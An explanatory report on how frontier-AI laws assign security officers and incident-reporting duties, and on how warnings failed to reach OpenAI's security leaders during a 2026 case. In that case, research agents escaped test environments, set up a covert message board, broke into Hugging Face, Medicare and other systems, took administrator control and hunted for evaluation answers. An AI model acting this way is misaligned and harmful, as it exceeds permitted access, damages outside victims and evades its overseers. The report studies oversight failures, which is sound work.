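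New York dropped the designation in an amending bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole of the earlier article. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, must now publish a framework describing its "internal governance practices". The framework need not name a senior person.

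New York requires a large developer to name a main, second and third contact in a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from government. A junior lawyer could do that job without becoming accountable for anything the company's agents did.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Both versions let a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This wording does not exclude the company's own staff, though legislators presumably had hackers and careless users in mind. A developer could therefore blame its security officer for a harm the officer had little control over, making the officer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

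### California and Illinois

The amendments to the RAISE Act brought New York's law closer to California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the two states use the same language for the duty to publish a framework. California therefore also regulates internal governance without requiring the developer to name an officer.

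SB 53 could still make an appointment matter legally. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a developer's published framework are binding, and that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework that a named officer will review every cyber evaluation before it starts, it breaks the law by skipping a review, even though the law never required the promise. But a cautious legal department can avoid this risk by leaving the officer out of the framework.

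Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized", which suggests that Illinois, too, lets the developer choose the officer. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Auditors must assess a company's internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They would almost certainly have to ask who runs those controls, so the audit may put some pressure on companies to be able to name someone. But the requirement is weaker than the one in the early print of New York's bill, which would have directed the auditor to examine the senior people's powers.

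### Responsible persons in China and the White House accord

China has more direct rules, in general security laws that predate the current AI industry. Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, requires network operators to determine who is responsible for network security. Article 27 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires handlers of "important data" to designate a person responsible for data security and a body to manage it.

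Both laws also provide for personal fines. Under Article 59 of the original Cybersecurity Law, officials could fine the person directly in charge between 5,000 and 50,000 yuan if the operator refused to correct a failure or the failure damaged network security. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the penalties. Under Article 45 of the Data Security Law, individuals face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the failure or the consequences are serious. The fines apply to the people directly responsible for the failure, who may or may not include the designated officer.

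The first law counts network owners, network managers and network service providers as network operators, so it should easily cover an AI company that runs a chatbot in mainland China. The second is less certain to apply, because it depends on whether the authorities treat the company's data as important. An American developer with no Chinese operations is largely outside both. The duties are to protect the operator's own networks and data, so they fit a theft of model weights better than a break-in by the company's own agent.

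The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three without naming an officer who must act on a warning. If it did name one, the committee and the auditor could question that officer.

### How quickly a developer must report

The deadlines apply to the company, whoever it puts in charge of meeting them.

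| Law or code | What must have happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | As above |
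| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | As above |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that support a reasonable belief | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
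| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate law enforcement or public safety authority |

The European deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The Illinois figures come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A future federal rule could replace some state deadlines. New York's new office may designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, which developers could then follow instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar process in Illinois.

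Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this duty from the code, which covers general-purpose models and has its own channel to the AI Office. Article 73 applies from August 2026, but EU legislators have deferred the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. An internal test of a general-purpose model would more naturally fall under the code.

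### An agent's break-in, discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in 2027, a developer learns that one of its agents left a cyber evaluation over the weekend, entered another company's systems and copied some files. Nobody was hurt, and the developer's model weights did not leave its own systems.

If the developer has signed the EU code, the five-day deadline probably applies, and the first report is due by Saturday. (The code uses "business days" for some other deadlines, so plain "days" presumably include weekends.) The report must cover the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the model involved, as far as the company knows them, but it doesn't yet have to include an analysis of root causes. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

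The reporting deadline applies to a "serious" breach, and a lawyer might argue that copying a few files doesn't qualify. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. European Commission drafters wrote that reporting covers "the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that tests are included, but Kodama and Chen describe the Act's safety duties as binding companies that deploy a sufficiently large model in the EU. A company that has released one model there and is testing another would be unwise to assume that the second is exempt.

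The state reporting deadlines probably do not start to run. California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to model weights or by loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which New York defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An autonomous cyberattack could fall into this category, but the one in the example is much too small. Even a collapse in the victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion, because New York excludes lost equity value.

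The remaining kind of incident is harder to rule out. In it, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a cyber evaluation is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the people running it. If the agent disguised its traffic so that the researchers would not notice it leaving, the exemption may not apply. Competent lawyers could then disagree about whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

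If the incident qualifies, New York allows 72 hours to report it, so the deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday, or earlier if the developer had enough facts before Monday. Illinois also allows 72 hours and presumably defines a qualifying incident similarly. California's deadline is the Tuesday 15 days after that Monday.

The 24-hour rule may not apply in the cases legislators seem to have written it for. In California and New York, it applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the agent had entered a hospital's systems and endangered patients without yet injuring anyone, the event might not count as a critical safety incident. A responsible company would call the authorities anyway, but the wording gives companies an excuse to wait.

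New York's 2025 version would probably have covered the original example, in which an agent escapes a test and breaks into a stranger's network. Its definition of a "safety incident" included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed both the duty to designate senior people and the definition most likely to have required a report of this kind of break-in.

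Security reporting usually assumes that an outsider attacks a system and that the victim is its operator. Pustozerova and colleagues state this assumption and focus on attacks against agents, though they note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have recently gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In those cases, the developer operates the attacking system and the victim is someone else. None of the reports in the table goes to that victim. New York lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the victim could file a report there if it knew whose agent was involved.

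A state government may eventually hear about the break-in even without an incident report. Large developers in California and New York must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company might discuss the break-in in a summary, but that could be months later, and the duty covers the company's assessment of risk, which need not describe each event.

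### When a company knows

A named officer could make a large difference in the first hours of an incident, because reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has yet decided that one did. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Suppose an engineer noticed an odd connection on Saturday morning and left a note in a chat channel, which the head of security read on Monday. If the engineer's knowledge counts and the incident qualifies, the report would be due on Tuesday morning, one day after the head of security read the note.

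Appointing an officer does not stop that time limit from running. Even if a company's rules let only the officer declare an incident, the facts would still be enough to start it under New York law. The appointment helps only if warnings reach the officer quickly, and Darley and Latané's experiment suggests that naming someone does not ensure this by itself.

California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company more room to argue that it discovered the incident only when somebody senior understood the logs. That argument would matter less with 15 days to report than with a shorter deadline. Under all these laws, it is sensible for a security officer to record when each person learned what, since a regulator may later count the deadline from a different point than the company did.

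### Protection for an officer who speaks up

A security officer may think the company should report an incident, but the chief executive may disagree. California's SB 53 gives the officer the most detailed protection. It covers employees who assess or manage the relevant risks, which would probably include a security officer working on frontier models. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this.

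Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. This channel is useful for an engineer but less so for a designated security officer, who would often be the person receiving the reports and may find it hard to stay anonymous when only a few people know the facts.

An older California law may protect the officer better. It covers all employees who tell a government agency or certain people in the company about what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. Kodama and Chen quote a clause that applies the law "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Without such a clause, an employer could argue that a security officer who reported a problem was only doing the job, not whistleblowing.

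Both protections have gaps. They may not cover an officer who believes that a modest break-in was wrong but neither illegal nor catastrophic. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include the hacked company, so an officer who called its head of security directly would need protection from another source. A rule against retaliation for reporting also does not stop a board from dismissing an officer because the break-in happened.

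New York's amended act, unlike California's, has no whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes this difference. Illinois's whistleblower obligations begin in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

In Europe, the code lists non-retaliation among "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture", next to anonymous staff surveys, so a company might argue that it is only one sign among several. Kodama and Chen put it more strongly, writing that signatories commit not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is stronger than the code. Since August 2026 it has given enforceable protection to staff whose contracts fall under EU law and who report violations of the AI Act. An officer employed in San Francisco under a California contract would normally have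 to rely on California law.

### Enforcement by December 2026

Of the four regimes with AI-specific incident deadlines, only California and the European Union had rules in force for frontier developers by December 2026. The European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls from August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, although signatories had been expected to follow the code for a year by then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the last weeks before those powers took effect.

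New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish frameworks and arrange audits. New York's new office will publish its first annual report on incidents in 2028 at the earliest, and the information in it will be anonymised and combined. The individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The annual report may show how many critical safety incidents developers disclosed, but not which companies had them or which officers were accountable for them.

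## How warnings failed to reach OpenAI's security leaders in 2026

OpenAI already had a chief information security officer (CISO) when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Dane Stuckey joined from the data company Palantir in October 2024 and at first shared the role with Matt Knight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). In May and again in June, staff noticed parts of what the agents were doing, but the company's security leaders still did not understand it in early July. The case is therefore a fair test of whether appointing a CISO is enough by itself.

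Nearly all of the chronology of events inside OpenAI comes from a technical report that the company published on August 26, 2026. Outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked the key findings, though they were working for OpenAI's lawyers. The company attributes decisions to "an internal team" or to on-call staff, without naming the people who made them.

The agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems with login credentials they had found online. Many of them were working on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation, and were looking for its answers.

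### May 26: a team sees agents on the internet

In May and June, OpenAI began training several new research models. It said in a shorter post about the incident that it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. By May 26, agents had accessed the internet and communicated with each other anyway. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents using the internet without permission.

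OpenAI does not identify the team or record that the team told the security department, opened an incident or stopped a run. The next human decision in its timeline comes a month later. Outsiders can't tell whether the team lacked the power to stop the run or had the power but saw no need to use it.

The CISO never received the warning, so his appointment alone made no difference here. An escalation rule might have helped. It would have been easy to write one that covered an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment, because the team could have determined whether this had happened without judging how dangerous it was.

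It is harder to guess how the CISO would have responded to a warning in May. The natural response would have been to fix the flaw and let training continue, which is roughly what OpenAI did in early July. Agents were back on the internet within two days of that repair. A warning in May would probably have prevented the July break-in only if the CISO had also stopped the training runs or made the researchers change them.

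Stopping in May might have produced a model less inclined to probe its surroundings, whereas by July OpenAI could only contain the model it had. That model, which was behind most of the attack, was in training while the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for such probing.

The May warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. The team had seen one agent's messages and some forbidden browsing, with no known victim. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. Staff who regularly see agents cheat may well treat another case as a bug for researchers to fix. Reporting every case to the CISO would overwhelm him, so a reporting rule would have to distinguish an agent that finds an answer on a permitted website from one that escapes its environment.

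### June 27: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an unusual scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

By late June, OpenAI's security incident responders knew about the message board, but their leaders either did not hear what they had found or did not grasp it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff knew what another team had seen in May.

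OpenAI doesn't explain who had final authority. The word "advised" suggests that someone else, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation, could have stopped the evaluation despite the advice. If so, the researchers could defend themselves by saying they followed the security staff's advice, and the security staff could respond that they had only an advisory role.

The advice was wrong but understandable, because a scan from a cyber evaluation looks like a normal part of the test. The May observation would have weakened that explanation, because it seems to have involved agents in training that were working on other tasks. When agents doing different kinds of work improvise the same message board, the cause is probably the models or the service they share, and it is easier to justify stopping to investigate.

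OpenAI's researchers could also have contributed a warning. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had trained a model to be highly persistent and then given it tasks it couldn't complete had reason to expect it to try something else. OpenAI established only during its investigation that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. But ExploitGym's creators had already claimed that some tasks might be impossible.

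A named officer would probably have had the best chance to change the outcome on June 27. This was two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems, and someone was already considering whether to stop. With only an escalation rule, the officer would have seen what the on-call staff saw and might have agreed with them. If the officer had also known what happened in May, that would have been grounds to stop the run, but without the authority to stop it, the officer would still have had to persuade whoever controlled it.

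Stopping would also have helped immediately. The agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before and kept it for more than a week before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

### July 5 to 7: a fast repair and a restart

The package service failed late on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. An alert followed on July 5, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised user and other changes that together showed an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, and a rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day.

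The security team dealt with the outage and the intruder with an administrator account, both problems that such teams train for, in under six hours. It did less well with the agents' communication through the message board, which was new. On-call staff had linked the board to ExploitGym eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time.

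OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again by a new route.

Responders had the authority they needed during these three days, since they were able to take down a service that much of the research department used. The important decision was to resume the evaluations, because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents and resuming set agents of the same kind to work again. After an ordinary intrusion, a security team removes the intruder and closes the hole before restoring the service. OpenAI doesn't state who approved the decision to resume.

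An officer with a written duty to approve the restart would have had to ask what caused the compromise, but might still have approved it. The leaders knew that a service had been patched and credentials revoked, which made a restart look reasonable. To refuse, the officer would have needed to know about the June finding, so on this date information from across teams would have helped more than extra authority. Even a week's delay would have prevented the break-in of July 11 to 13, although the same model might have escaped in a later run.

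### July 19: five and a half hours

The break-in was over before the next alert. Hugging Face had disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store and took control of one of OpenAI's underlying machines. On July 20, investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

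An officer with the authority to stop work would have prevented both of those losses by halting all cyber evaluations at 13:00. But responders traced the alert to ExploitGym only after some investigation, and at 13:00 they may not have known which work to stop. The officer would then have had to halt a great deal of research because of one odd alert, which few people would do without a rule to back them up. A faster decision would still have come too late for Hugging Face, though the company could have learned sooner who its intruder was.

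### What Stuckey knew, and when

Accounts conflict on what OpenAI knew in early July. Fortune (2026), drawing on remarks OpenAI executives made in August, reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and revoked their ability to post. Stuckey wrote on X the same month that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that investigators' theory of events that day was very different from what the company knew by the time he wrote.

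The two accounts are compatible if responders closed the message board without their leaders understanding what it was. OpenAI's repairs on July 5 and 6 removed the shared login that agents had used to post, and the responders could have removed it only to keep intruders out. But Stuckey's "we" can't refer to the whole company, because some staff had known about the board since May or June.

Journalists asked OpenAI why those staff had apparently not told Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said that continuing work would improve coordination. OpenAI's closest statement to an explanation is a remark in the technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

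The remark is plausible, and it fits the gap that cyber evaluations tend to create between safety and security teams. Alternatively, staff may have assumed that somebody closer to the problem had reported it, as the students in Darley and Latané's experiment may have done, or they may have told a manager who took it no further. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A rule about whom to tell helps people who didn't know, but it does little for people who told a manager and heard nothing back.

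Thompson rejected "I didn't know" as an excuse for executives who should have expected trouble. On that view, Stuckey's ignorance of the message board matters less than whether he had good reason to believe he would hear about something like it.

### What outside critics add

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) went further, reporting that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI's teams failed to raise alarms in late May. The Stack wrote in a separate article that the team that saw the forbidden internet access "took no decisive action".

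These are harsher readings of OpenAI's own account and don't add independent evidence. The charge of failing to act seems fair for June 27, when staff considered stopping and advised against it. Whether it is fair for May 26 depends on whether the team understood what it had seen, and OpenAI hasn't said.

*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found traces of suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents dating back to May 13. The agents had apparently hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to send the site oddly structured files. Other researchers who examined his findings agreed that this resembled an attempt to find a way in, but saw no sign that it had worked. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a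 "clear warning sign".

OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its technical report does describe an agent using one exposed Hugging Face login that day, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. If they are right, no escalation rule would have helped on May 13, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the probing. An outsider found it weeks after OpenAI completed what it called a thorough investigation.

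Months before the break-in, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in DT Next. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly, and the employees said no new security protocols followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

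DT Next does not identify the executives who received the emails, so they are not evidence against Stuckey personally. But they suggest that OpenAI had problems beyond information failing to reach executives. Employees also told the newspaper that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. An engineer with a warning in June could therefore plausibly have taken it to either Stuckey or Brockman.

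### The rules OpenAI announced

OpenAI already had an incident response plan for AI safety. In the technical report, it promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning model actions that the developers did not intend. The protocol lists triggers graded by severity, such as an agent trying to get past a boundary, agents coordinating without permission, and an agent getting around another company's security. It will cover reports from employees as well as automated alerts, so the observation of May 26 would fall under it.

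OpenAI is extending software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and it aims for automated alerts to reach security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

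On June 27, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, an evaluation stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. Paged responders may also end an experiment themselves. That is close to stop authority, and it goes further than anything in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for a run already under way.

OpenAI also promised to clarify decision rights, the written rules on who may pause or end work, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties and approve a return to normal. The last of these would cover the July 7 restart.

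The table below applies the announced rules to each date, assuming, generously, that they had been in force and staff had followed them.

| Date | What the rules would have required | Why the outcome might not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Staff escalate forbidden internet access and unauthorised coordination | Leaders might have patched the flaw and let training continue |
| June 27 | The teams pause the evaluation unless they can show a false alarm | Responders might have counted hacking by a cyber evaluation as a false alarm |
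| July 5–7 | Someone with a written right to do so approves the restart | That person might not have heard about the June finding |
| July 19 | The teams pause the work within about an hour of the alert | Responders did not know at first which evaluation was responsible |

The phrase "false positive" in OpenAI's pause rule makes June 27 a difficult case. The alert that day was accurate, but the activity came from an authorised test, so a tired responder could call it a false positive. The escalation triggers would help because they list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, whatever the test was for. OpenAI also attached the 30-minute rule to its reasoning monitor, whereas conventional security tools raised the alerts in June and July.

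OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, though the company built the system knowing what it had to catch. In June, people investigated an alert from a tool and the evaluation still continued, so an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had made a different decision.

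### Teams as owners

The technical report assigns ownership to teams. OpenAI promises to identify "with more specificity" which teams must take part in a response, but does not mention any one person who must decide. Its review of the incident went through a panel called the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of directors. The 30-minute rule shows one risk of dividing ownership of security. It relies on three teams agreeing that an alert is false, and the run continues if each team waits for another to call the pause.

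At the time of the report, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it paged failed to respond. This would make it less important to have one named person available overnight, but it would not settle who is accountable to the board if all three teams respond promptly and wrongly clear an alert.

### September 20 and after

Soon after the new arrangements were in place, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had found a gap in the filtering of a restricted training environment on September 20, and that the company's kill switch had failed. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI later said its monitor had caught this, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The company paused training of its most powerful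 models within a week and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

In both May and September, models in training reached the internet from environments that were supposed to prevent it. OpenAI recorded no response to the May incident for a month, but it stopped its most important work within days of the September one, which is encouraging. The new rules may explain the faster response. However, September came two months after the worst incident in the company's history, when engineers would probably have reported such an event, and executives would have listened, even without the rules. A similar event in a year without a major incident would be a better test of the rules.

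The kill switch failed, and an officer's right to stop a run is of little use if the order doesn't take effect. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system intended to fix this. Every research job gets an identifier, and the software running the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The monitor can give the order itself, and if Control Room breaks down, the models it covers stop producing output until it recovers. The Insider reported that this last safeguard already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon extend to the rest.

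CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to intervene. On July 19 that decision took more than five hours, so a faster switch would have removed only part of the delay. Control Room would also have made it easier to stop the right job once responders had identified it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

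OpenAI published a broader account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This closes a gap from the summer, when monitoring of models' reasoning focused on internal coding and left much research unmonitored. The change does not show how quickly alerts reach people or whether the teams pause when they are unsure.

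Outside evaluators may be able to learn from OpenAI's intervention records how long staff took to act on each alert and how often they let a run continue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, would see those records and the behaviour that OpenAI's systems had flagged. METR is to assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators had not yet published their findings when ITPro reported the agreements. That same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

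## Telling victims, evaluators and governments about an incident

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, its developer may be the only one who can tell the victim where the intruder came from. The developer's designated security officer therefore also has work outside the company: telling the people affected, preserving evidence, informing the authorities and deciding what to publish. Little of this can begin until somebody connects the break-in with the developer's agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that connection on July 20, 2026, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

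### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had closed the holes the agents used, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them, and it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

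OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this message to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. When OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, the company saw no link with Hugging Face.

A routine warning revealed the link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the break-in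 the following day.

Press accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI knew its agent was responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* says OpenAI realised on July 16, citing Reuters. But Security Affairs' *Reuters* quotes Reuters as saying that OpenAI realised only *after* Hugging Face's post of July 16, and adds that the companies first discussed the breach around July 20. If OpenAI had known on July 16, its customer enquiry would have been misleading, but Reuters' wording fits OpenAI's account.

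A known security contact at OpenAI might have helped, because Hugging Face had an OpenAI server name in its evidence and could have asked that person about it. OpenAI does not say, though, when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there had recognised it. A known contact at Hugging Face would have changed little, since OpenAI reached the company both times it tried.

The best opportunity was probably the message of July 17. A customer would normally ask a supplier whether it had lost the customer's data. Two security officers who knew each other might also have compared the server names, accounts and internet addresses that appeared in the attack, even if OpenAI didn't suspect its own involvement. One match would have been enough to link the attack to OpenAI. The break-in was over by July 17, but OpenAI could still have stopped the agents before they took administrator control of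 one of its research clusters on July 19.

OpenAI also had some reason to ask. Hugging Face had written that the attacker's software appeared to be built on a security research tool, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had removed an intruder from a service that its own cyber evaluations used. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and the leaders handling OpenAI's July 5 incident did not know what the agents had been doing there.

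A contact at OpenAI could have been useful to Hugging Face even without the link. Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for cyber work. A security officer at OpenAI could perhaps have arranged this within hours of a call, although Hugging Face also saw an advantage in keeping the stolen credentials on its own machines.

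### The other victims

OpenAI's first public statement named only Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly.

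The victim of an incident on a cloud service may be a customer rather than the company that runs it. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an agent had broken into a customer's assets. Modal's own platform was intact. A developer that tells only the cloud company relies on it to inform the customer, so the officer needs to ask the company to confirm that it has done so.

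Other sites were much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found nearly 30 edits by the agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times and in the process wrote somebody's access key into a log that anyone could read. The key's owner most needed a warning, but may have had no connection with Vanderbilt. An agreement between the security officers of large companies would not have gotten a warning to either the teacher or the key's owner.

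### Medicare: 84 days

On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public data. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing past incidents. On September 10, it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

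The email arrived 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for at least the first 44 days, and at least ten more days passed between discovery and notice. If OpenAI discovered the break-in at the start of August, it waited about 40 days to give notice.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company wanted "to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the episode as a technical matter and had wanted to reach "the technical counterparties".

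OpenAI staff looking for a technical counterpart at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, ended up writing to a general inbox. Having a named contact would have helped, but it would not have made OpenAI write sooner, because the company was still waiting for more facts. A message to a technical counterpart might also have left ministers uninformed, which was part of the complaint. Kwon told the inquiry that several parts of government should hear about such a case, so an officer would need both a technical and a political contact.

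Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. This makes the delay harder to defend. The victim of an ordinary break-in may notice it and protect itself, but the agency apparently depended on OpenAI for its first warning.

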